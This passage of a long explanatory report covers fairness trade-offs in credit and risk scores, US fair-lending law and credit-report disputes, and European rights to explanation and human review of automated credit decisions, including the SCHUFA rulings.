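It seems a fair lender should keep each of these equal across groups. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applicants, with the PPV fixed at 50% and the FNR at 40% in both.

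| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| Defaulters refused (60% of them) | 120 | 60 |
| Good payers refused (one for each defaulter) | 120 | 60 |
| Share of good payers refused | 15% | 6.7% |

A good payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be turned away, although two of the three measures are identical. The same steps work with letters. If p is the base rate, the lender refuses defaulters who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers. Dividing by the share of good payers, 1 − p, gives

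FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In practice, the only exception is when the lender never refuses a good payer.

The lender could equalise the false positive rates, but it would then miss a larger share of defaulters in one group than in the other. Suppose it cut group A's rate to 6.7% and kept the PPV at 50%. It would refuse 53 good payers and 53 defaulters in that group and approve the other 147 defaulters. It would then miss 73% of defaulters in group A and 40% in group B.

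Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the conflict, because a version of it applies to the scores themselves. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose that good payers receive an average predicted risk of g, that defaulters receive an average of d, and that both averages are the same in every group. A group's overall average is then (1 − p)g + pd. Calibration requires that average to equal p, which means

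p = g/(1 − d + g)

If scores are calibrated and the averages g and d are 5% and 55%, the base rate p must be 10%. A group with a base rate of 20% therefore can't have calibrated scores with the same two averages. The exception is perfect prediction, where g is 0%, d is 100%, and any base rate is possible.

### The COMPAS dispute

Journalists and a software company argued about these measures in 2016, before most people knew that the measures conflict. In *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who was arrested again within two years. In the table, a flag means a medium or high score.

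| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to be flagged than white defendants who didn't, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to be missed. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate. Both were right about the numbers. Putting the other three figures into Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, which match the recorded rates apart from rounding. With base rates this far apart, Northpointe could not have kept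 the PPVs close while equalising both error rates.

Neither measure is enough to establish whether the score was fair. A false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. If the police started arresting many more low-risk Black people for trivial offences, the share of harmless Black defendants who were flagged would drop, because the arrests would add many harmless defendants but few flags. Northpointe's measure is unreliable if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, because some of the "correct" flags in the last row would then reflect policing.

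A single cutoff makes sense in lending because it holds everyone to the same level of risk. To equalize false positive rates across groups, a lender might have to approve an applicant from one group and refuse an applicant from another when both score 566. Many people would call that unfair too, and US law forbids it if the groups are racial. But under a single cutoff, good payers in the higher-risk group face more refusals than good payers in the other group, through no fault of their own.

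### Human lenders and automated lenders

A score with unequal errors may still be fairer than the loan officer it replaces. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, tests for discrimination in the prices of mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. The two companies charge lenders a fee for default risk that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. After paying it, the lender bears almost none of the risk, so differences in interest rates between borrowers in the same fee band shouldn't reflect their chance of default.

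In the 2019 working paper, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. The gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that took applications online than at lenders that dealt with people face to face. The version published in 2022 is less favourable to automation. It found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for these loans, and a smaller gap at the online lenders only for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

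Removing the loan officer therefore didn't eliminate the price difference. One explanation the team considers is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. Software can do that as well as a person, and a perfectly fair credit score would not prevent it.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture of automation. It examines the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders issued government-backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Online lenders with automated systems made less than a fifth of all loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. These lenders were especially important in places with more racial hostility. When conventional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms also rose.

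The government carried the risk of default in that programme, so the software mostly checked documents rather than predicting repayment. The software also made small loans cheaper to process, and Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans. The study is good evidence that removing human discretion can help, but we can learn little from it about scores.

### More accurate models

A more accurate model can also widen the gap in interest rates between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Andreas Fuster and three co-authors fitted a logistic regression and a more flexible machine-learning model to the same American mortgages. The flexible model predicted default better overall, but it was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. In a simulated market, using the flexible model led to slightly more approvals in every group but larger differences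 in interest rates. Most of the increase came from the model finding complicated patterns in ordinary loan data, and little came from it working out people's race.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found a similar pattern and tested ways to correct it. It used data on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The approval ratio in the table is the approval rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group divided by the rate for other applicants, so 1 means equal approval rates.

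| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

A ratio of 0.67 could mean that the lender approves 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of everyone else. The logistic regression produced that ratio without any sensitive attributes as inputs. It also approved good payers from the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often than other good payers.

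Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The second predicts an applicant's group from the first one's predictions, and the first is trained to predict default while making the second less accurate. The first model still ranked applicants better than the logistic regression did, with a much smaller gap. A simpler method, reweighing, gives some past loans more weight in training so that group and repayment are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011.

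The cost in money may be larger, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants. Alcarva also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), where lower is better. The logistic regression scored 0.162. Giving every applicant a risk of 15.2%, the default rate in the full data, would have scored 0.129. Unless the test sample had a much higher default rate, the model's predicted risks were poorly calibrated. A lender that used them to set a cutoff could lose money, with or without the correction.

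Still, the comparison shows that narrowing a gap between groups doesn't always require giving up much accuracy, even though the mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once. At this lender, some large reductions in the gap made the score only slightly worse at ranking people.

### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, federal law gave American lenders a reason to look for such steps in all consumer lending. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's rule could be illegal because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applied disparate impact to credit under the name "effects test". A lender could break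 the law with a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice couldn't reasonably meet as well.

If Alcarva's lender had been American, a rejected applicant could have cited the neural network's approval ratio of 0.58. The lender would have defended the network as its most accurate model. The applicant could then have pointed to the debiased version and asked whether the extra accuracy justified the wider gap in approval rates. The test allowed unequal approval rates only if lenders could justify them.

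The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral practice is illegal only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

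The agency argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Act has no phrase like the one in the Fair Housing Act that also forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied heavily on that phrase in 2015, when it held that housing law covers disparate impact. The Federal Reserve had based the effects test on reports by congressional committees, but the CFPB gives more weight to the text of the law.

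The agency also fears that lenders worried about lawsuits will adjust their policies by race, which could violate the Constitution, or abandon new methods that might extend credit to more people. It says the effects test could also burden companies that develop or use AI models.

About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Some pointed out that the section of the Fair Housing Act on mortgage lending does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it in the same 2015 decision. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices and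 named *Griggs* as a guide.

The wording gives the agency a serious argument, though the Senate report makes it hard to believe that Congress in 1976 meant to exclude effects. The agency's practical case is weaker. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objected that the agency had not produced any concrete example of the harm it feared. The concern about race has some basis, since both of Alcarva's corrections use group membership during training. But a lender can also narrow a gap without adjusting for race, by adding rent payments to thin credit files.

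Opponents also warned that intent is hard to prove, especially with AI models. Kleinberg and his co-authors had argued in 2019 that formulas make discrimination easier to detect. An examiner can still measure a neural network's approval ratio, but can't tell from it why the lender chose the network, which is what matters under the new rule. The CFPB also declined to say whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' race from other data to check their own results.

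### Lawsuits and state rules

The agency's reading may not last, because courts have the final say on what the Act means. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts held that it does, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

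The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). They want to restore the effects test and reverse two other parts of the rule. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and the other restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that discrimination persists in new and disguised forms, including in AI-based products. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

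A borrower's protection depends on the kind of loan and where she lives. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, but the woman's $6,000 personal loan would normally fall outside it, which leaves her with state law. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that other federal agencies have also stopped enforcing disparate impact, including the Federal Trade Commission in August. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

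Lenders are challenging some of the state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB raised the same objection to the effects test.

A judge can decide whether the law covers unequal effects, but not how much of a gap between groups comes from thin credit files and how much from real differences in risk. A lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants with thin files from each group, including those below its cutoff, and adding rent and bank records to half of the files before scoring them. It could then compare how often people in each group who repaid had scored below the cutoff. If the extra records closed most of the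 gap, thin files were the main cause, and better data would be the remedy. If the gap remained and the groups defaulted at different rates, the lender or a legislature would have to decide which kind of error to equalise.

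## Notice, reasons and disputes in American credit law

Adding rent and bank records to a credit file helps a borrower only if the records are accurate, and American law leaves much of the checking to borrowers. Anyone who accepts automated lending on the condition that borrowers have enforceable rights therefore needs evidence that borrowers find errors in their files and get them corrected. Americans have had such rights for more than fifty years, so there is a long history to examine.

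### Two laws

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people. It requires bureaus to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. People can see their files and dispute anything they think is wrong or incomplete. The bureau then generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete any entry that proves inaccurate or that it can't verify. Most negative entries expire, usually after seven years, even if they are true. A 2003 amendment entitles everyone to a free report from each national bureau once a year.

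Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her or offers worse terms, it must give the main reasons in what lawyers call an adverse action notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress's stated aim when it amended the Act in 1976 was that people should learn, for example, that they already owed too much, instead of hearing only that they didn't meet a lender's standards. Under the regulation, which BankersOnline quotes, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

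A lender that relied on a credit file must also name the bureau that supplied it. In the model notice that CustomsMobile reproduces, the lender adds that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't explain it. The woman with a score of 566 therefore has to ask the lender about the decision and the bureau about the file. She can get a free copy of the file if she asks within 60 days.

### How a lender chooses the reasons

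The regulation does not fix how many reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and reports the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The reference group can be people who scored at or just above the cutoff, or all applicants. The table applies both methods to the woman's scorecard, using invented averages.

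| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 18 | 20 | 2 | 34 | 16 |
| Last serious late payment | 26 | 34 | 8 | 40 | 14 |
| Age of oldest account | 14 | 13 | none | 20 | 6 |
| Recent applications | 8 | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

If the lender compares her with people who barely passed, her main problem is the late payment three years ago, followed by her recent applications and then her card balance. If it compares her with all applicants, the card balance comes first. Both lists are lawful, but they suggest different remedies. She can't undo the late payment, but she would get the loan if she paid her card down far enough. If the lender used the first method and gave only two reasons, the notice wouldn't mention the card.

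She will probably learn her score, because a lender that used a credit score generally has to disclose it. But she won't learn that the cutoff was 574, that she missed it by eight points, or that half the limit is the balance that matters. The lender doesn't even have to explain how a factor counted against her. According to the commentary, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most borrowers could guess that their residence was too short, but an applicant given "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples, can't tell whether her car is too old or too new.

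The notice is more useful for finding errors than for planning. Someone who has never paid late will know that something is wrong when she reads that the lender refused her a loan because of a late payment.

### Reasons from complex models

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of many machine-learning models. Suppose a model takes off 10 points for a high card balance, 10 for a short credit history, and a total of 40 for both. An applicant with both problems would gain 30 points by paying down her card. If her history were already long, the same payment would gain her only 10. The card balance accounts for somewhere between 10 and 30 of the 40 lost points, depending on which problem the lender imagines fixing first. Splitting the difference gives 20, but that is a convention, and with many factors another convention could change which reason ranks first.

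In May 2022 the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons (CFPB, 2022). It later told lenders that they could not just tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms when none of the items described the real reason (CFPB, 2023).

Neither statement is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 statement on how to investigate disputes, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. Russell Vought, the acting director, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

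The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The April 2026 rule that ended the effects test did not change the section on notices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out. The commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone is therefore not exempt. Borrowers have lost a federal agency's explicit commitment to apply that duty to complex models, but NCLC (2025) explains how borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

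California's privacy regulator finalised new rules in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Businesses that use software to make significant decisions, including decisions about loans, will have to notify people beforehand and explain on request how the software was used. In many cases they must also offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The rules may do little for the woman with 566 and are likely to matter more to job applicants, because the state privacy law behind them largely exempts data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act and federal financial privacy law already cover.

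### From a dispute to a code

Suppose the late payment in the woman's file belongs to a stranger with a similar name. According to the CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), to dispute it online at that time she would have picked one or two of 29 codes, such as the one for an account that belongs to someone with a similar name. If she had written a letter instead, an employee of the credit bureau would have picked the code for her.

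Bureaus settled about 15% of disputes themselves, including repeat disputes with no new information. They sent the other 85% to the lender that had supplied the entry, through e-OSCAR, a network that the three national bureaus and a smaller one own jointly. Each message had room for up to 255 characters of explanation, and about a quarter of messages included any. The bureaus generally didn't forward bank statements or letters, although the law required them to pass on all relevant information.

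An employee at the lender typically looked up the account in the lender's own records and chose one of four replies: the entry is correct, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud. The bureau generally followed the lender's reply. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report for the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), calls this "parroting".

This procedure can easily fail the woman. The lender's records correctly show that a customer paid late, but the bureau mistakenly put that customer's account in her file. The bureau is therefore asking the lender to check the only information that is correct. The CFPB warned in 2012 that lenders were likely to confirm entries of this kind. Disputes about other problems turn out differently.

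| Problem | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau lists a debt she has paid | Corrected | The lender's records show the payment |
| The lender credited her payment to another account | Uncertain | The lender checks the entry against the records that contain the mistake |
| The bureau filed one of her good accounts under a separate identity | No dispute | The account is missing from the copy she sees |
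| The lender receives a different version of her file | No dispute | Lenders may supply fewer identifying details than she does, so the bureau may match different records |
| She really did pay late, because she was in hospital | The entry stays | The entry is accurate |

In one four-month period in 2012, lenders confirmed 22% of disputed entries, changed 61% and had about 13% deleted. The bureaus deleted or changed another 4% because the lender hadn't replied in time. The 61% can include changes unrelated to the borrower's complaint, because many large lenders updated an account with its latest balance whenever a dispute arrived. A borrower who disputed a late payment could be counted in the 61% even if only the balance changed and the late payment stayed.

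A 2015 settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general required the bureaus to make a range of reforms. But Wu and colleagues found cases in which lenders still ignored documents and bureaus still accepted whatever the lender told them. The cases came from lawsuits and complaints, so the report can't show how often this happens.

ProPublica (2026) describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit score fell about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her.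 She sued all three bureaus the next month.

### How many files contain errors

The best evidence on how common errors are comes from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study published in 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 people, and a trained assistant reviewed each person's credit reports with them, 2,968 reports in all. The researchers encouraged participants to dispute possible errors that mattered, then had FICO recalculate the score on any report that changed. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, presented the results to a Senate subcommittee.

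| Result | People | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one entry | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

The study treated any change as proof of an error, so automatic balance updates may have inflated the 21%. The last two rows are more reliable signs of harm. The FTC reported that about one person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. Wu and colleagues apply the 5% rate to the 208 million Americans with credit files and estimate that about 10 million have errors serious enough to cost them money or a loan.

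A 2011 study commissioned by the bureaus' trade association found a smaller problem. Corrections raised the score by 25 points or more on 0.93% of reports, according to the CFPB's 2012 paper. Much of the difference arises because the industry study counted reports instead of people. If everyone had three reports and no two of these corrections fell on the same person, about 2.8% of people would be affected. The study also gave participants no personal coaching, and people reading a credit report without help probably miss more errors.

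Even the FTC's figures leave out some errors. Participants couldn't see accounts that the bureaus had filed under another identity, and they had little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour. Another 56 people disputed entries and got no change, and some of them may have been right.

In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the entries were correct, but 84 still thought at least one was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken, since people forget late payments and may not recognise the name of a company that bought their debt. In the bureaus' favour, the follow-up also found that deleted entries had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose files had changed.

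Unlike these participants, most people have no trained helper and no reason to look. The CFPB estimated that at most 44 million people a year saw their files in 2010 and 2011, when each bureau held files on more than 200 million adults. Only about 1 million of them had requested a copy after a notice of refusal or worse terms, although such a notice is the law's clearest prompt to check.

### Complaints since 2023

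Nobody has repeated the FTC study on the same scale, so the newest national figures come from complaints. Monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million for all of 2025. Of the complaints they received, companies closed 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected file, and 51% with only an explanation. Most of the rest got an administrative reply, such as a statement that the company suspected fraud.

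The CFPB attributes part of the surge in complaints to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, and one person can complain about several companies at once. The surge therefore doesn't mean that files became many times less accurate. Some credit repair firms charge customers to challenge true entries, so a bureau that deleted everything people complained about would end up with less accurate files.

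Relief rates also differed widely between the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and fewer than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline. In January 2025 it had agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a binding order from the CFPB. The next month, the CFPB's new leadership halted most of the agency's work, and the agency later dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion.

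In a statement on its complaint system, the agency replies that the three bureaus together granted relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and that companies had been using different definitions of relief (CFPB). Different definitions make it risky to compare Experian with Equifax, but they don't explain why Experian's own rate collapsed, unless Experian changed its definition. The larger total doesn't explain the collapse either, since nearly all of that relief must have come from the other two bureaus.

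Experian says that it investigates all legitimate complaints and that credit repair firms mislead people. But it can't easily argue that the people complaining skipped the ordinary dispute process. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers complaints from people who said they had already disputed the error, and by 2024 Experian was confirming an earlier dispute about as often as consumers reported one, roughly 90% of the time. Equifax and TransUnion did so in less than 40% of cases.

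Sheppard's postcard suggests that screening out credit repair firms also catches real borrowers. These borrowers are false positives too, and they have a hard time proving that they wrote the letters the bureau refuses to believe. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, and a single national bureau returned more than 90% of them.

### Who pays for accuracy

Wu and colleagues argue that these failures occur because the bureaus' customers are the lenders and debt collectors who buy the files, not the borrowers, who can't switch bureaus. The group's earlier 2009 report found bureaus matching accounts to people on only seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number. Wu and colleagues argue that lenders prefer this loose matching because they would rather see a bad debt that isn't the applicant's than miss one that is.

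That preference makes sense for the woman's lender, which loses $5,000 on a default and earns only $250 on a repaid loan. Suppose a loose matching rule identifies one future defaulter and wrongly ruins the files of 19 good borrowers. The lender avoids a $5,000 loss and forgoes $4,750 in earnings, so it is $250 better off. Lenders want files that are accurate on the whole, because errors make scores less predictive, but they have much less reason to care about the 19 good borrowers.

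Investigations also cost the bureau money, while most of the benefit goes to the borrower. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 employees responding to disputes over 38 million entries in 2021. If each employee worked 2,000 hours a year and they examined every entry themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds per entry. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

Regulators and courts can make poor investigations more expensive. Equifax's steadier record under its order fits this explanation, though one company is weak evidence. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, alleging sham investigations, which Experian denies. A judge refused to dismiss the case that October, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in early 2026, according to the CFPB. Goodwin expected little new federal enforcement in 2026, which leaves more of it to the states and private lawsuits. Wu and colleagues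 also want a right to appeal a bureau's decision and a right to ask a court to order a correction. These would fill two of the gaps Stewart identified, the lack of a forum and of a remedy.

The American system is therefore best at correcting errors that a borrower can see and that a lender's records contradict. It is worse at correcting errors when the bureau has confused two people or the lender's own records are wrong, and it does not help someone whose file is accurate but misleading.

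The FTC could measure the gap by repeating its study with independent examiners. The examiners would compare a random sample of files with lenders' records and proof of identity, and search for misfiled accounts, so that the error count no longer depended on what people noticed. They could then send half of the errors they found through the ordinary dispute process and give the other half to investigators who read the documents and phone both sides. The difference in correction rates would measure what the bureaus' quick investigations miss. The examiners could also ask people beforehand which errors they already knew about, since people can't dispute errors they don't know about.

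## European rights to an explanation and a human review

American law gives a rejected borrower reasons and lets her dispute her file, but it doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider the refusal. European law often entitles her to find out how the software reached its result, give her own account and have a person reconsider the decision. It is therefore the most ambitious test of the view that automation is acceptable if people have rights they can enforce.

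### From a French law to Article 22

A French law of January 1978 barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public agencies and companies could use such profiles, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People could also find out and contest the reasoning behind an automated result that an organisation used against them. A European directive of 1995 required every member state to adopt a similar rule, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule in May 2018.

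Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if three conditions hold. If the woman with a score of 566 lived in the EU, her refusal would meet all of them:

- There must be a decision, and refusing a loan is one.
- Software alone must make it. No employee read her application. Even if someone had clicked "confirm" on every result, data protection authorities would still regard the decision as automated, because they expect a reviewer to have real power to change it.
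- It must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out the exceptions. An organisation may let software decide when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In every case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

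The woman's lender would probably rely on the contract exception. She could then ask for a person to review her case, and could explain to the reviewer that she was in hospital when she paid late. Article 22 provides this forum but sets no standard for what would justify a different decision. Stewart found that such a standard is one of the five things a challenge needs.

### A score as a decision

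PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA* reports that SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people. One of them, called OQ in court papers, was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score and a broad description of its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them because it considered that information a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

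Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's calculation could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

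The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank would have to explain a formula it had never seen. If a loan officer had signed the refusal, it might not even have counted as a purely automated decision. Treating the calculation of the score as the decision closes the gap, because a bureau always calculates its scores by computer.

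This makes sense when a bank treats a score as a pass mark, but it has an odd result when two banks use the same score differently. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a cutoff, while the other reads the score alongside payslips and a letter from the applicant. SCHUFA's calculation is a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing both times and may not know how either bank uses the score.

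The ruling also left SCHUFA with few exceptions to rely on. The contract exception covers a contract between the person and the organisation that makes the decision, but a borrower's contract is with the bank. The remaining exceptions are consent and national law. Germany had a law on scoring, but it regulated how companies used scores rather than how bureaus produced them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough.

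### What the bureau has to explain

The GDPR's closest wording to a "right to an explanation" is in its preamble, which is not binding by itself. The phrase does not appear in the articles. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of one person's result.

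The CJEU settled most of that argument on 27 February 2025 in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, an American credit information company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating, and the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), companies must disclose how they arrive at a rating and how individual factors influence it.

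Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would satisfy this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The woman in the scorecard example could be told in one sentence that she would have scored 588 and passed with a card balance below half the limit.

SCHUFA's older scores were much harder to explain in this way. According to Blasek (2025), the bureau used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and some of the criteria were difficult to explain. Changing 250 criteria one at a time takes 250 tests, but changing every pair takes 31,125. The bureau would have to choose which results to report, and the customer couldn't tell whether the bureau had left out a more useful one.

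The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to keep part of its method confidential as a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The company can't simply refuse, as SCHUFA had refused OQ.

In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied these principles to SCHUFA. A lender had rejected a borrower with a score of 85.96%, and the court held that SCHUFA had to tell her the specific factors and weights behind it, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. People can learn little from a score alone. If hers is the chance that a borrower will pay, about one in seven such borrowers won't, even though 86% would be a good school mark. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at a risk of just under 5%, so it would refuse her.

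Taylor Wessing points out that explanations could also help people prove the damage a wrong score has caused, such as a higher interest rate. It cites a recent case in Hamburg in which a borrower recovered extra interest.

### The German rulings of October 2026

The 2023 judgment left national courts to decide in each case whether a score had been decisive. German courts disagreed, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it. Two months later, in OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court held that there is no automated decision if the score is one criterion among several and the company is genuinely free to depart from it. The mere possibility that the score had influenced the company was not enough to make the decision automated.

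The Nuremberg approach follows the CJEU's wording closely, but it would require a borrower to prove how a bank makes its decisions without access to the bank's internal processes, which is almost impossible.

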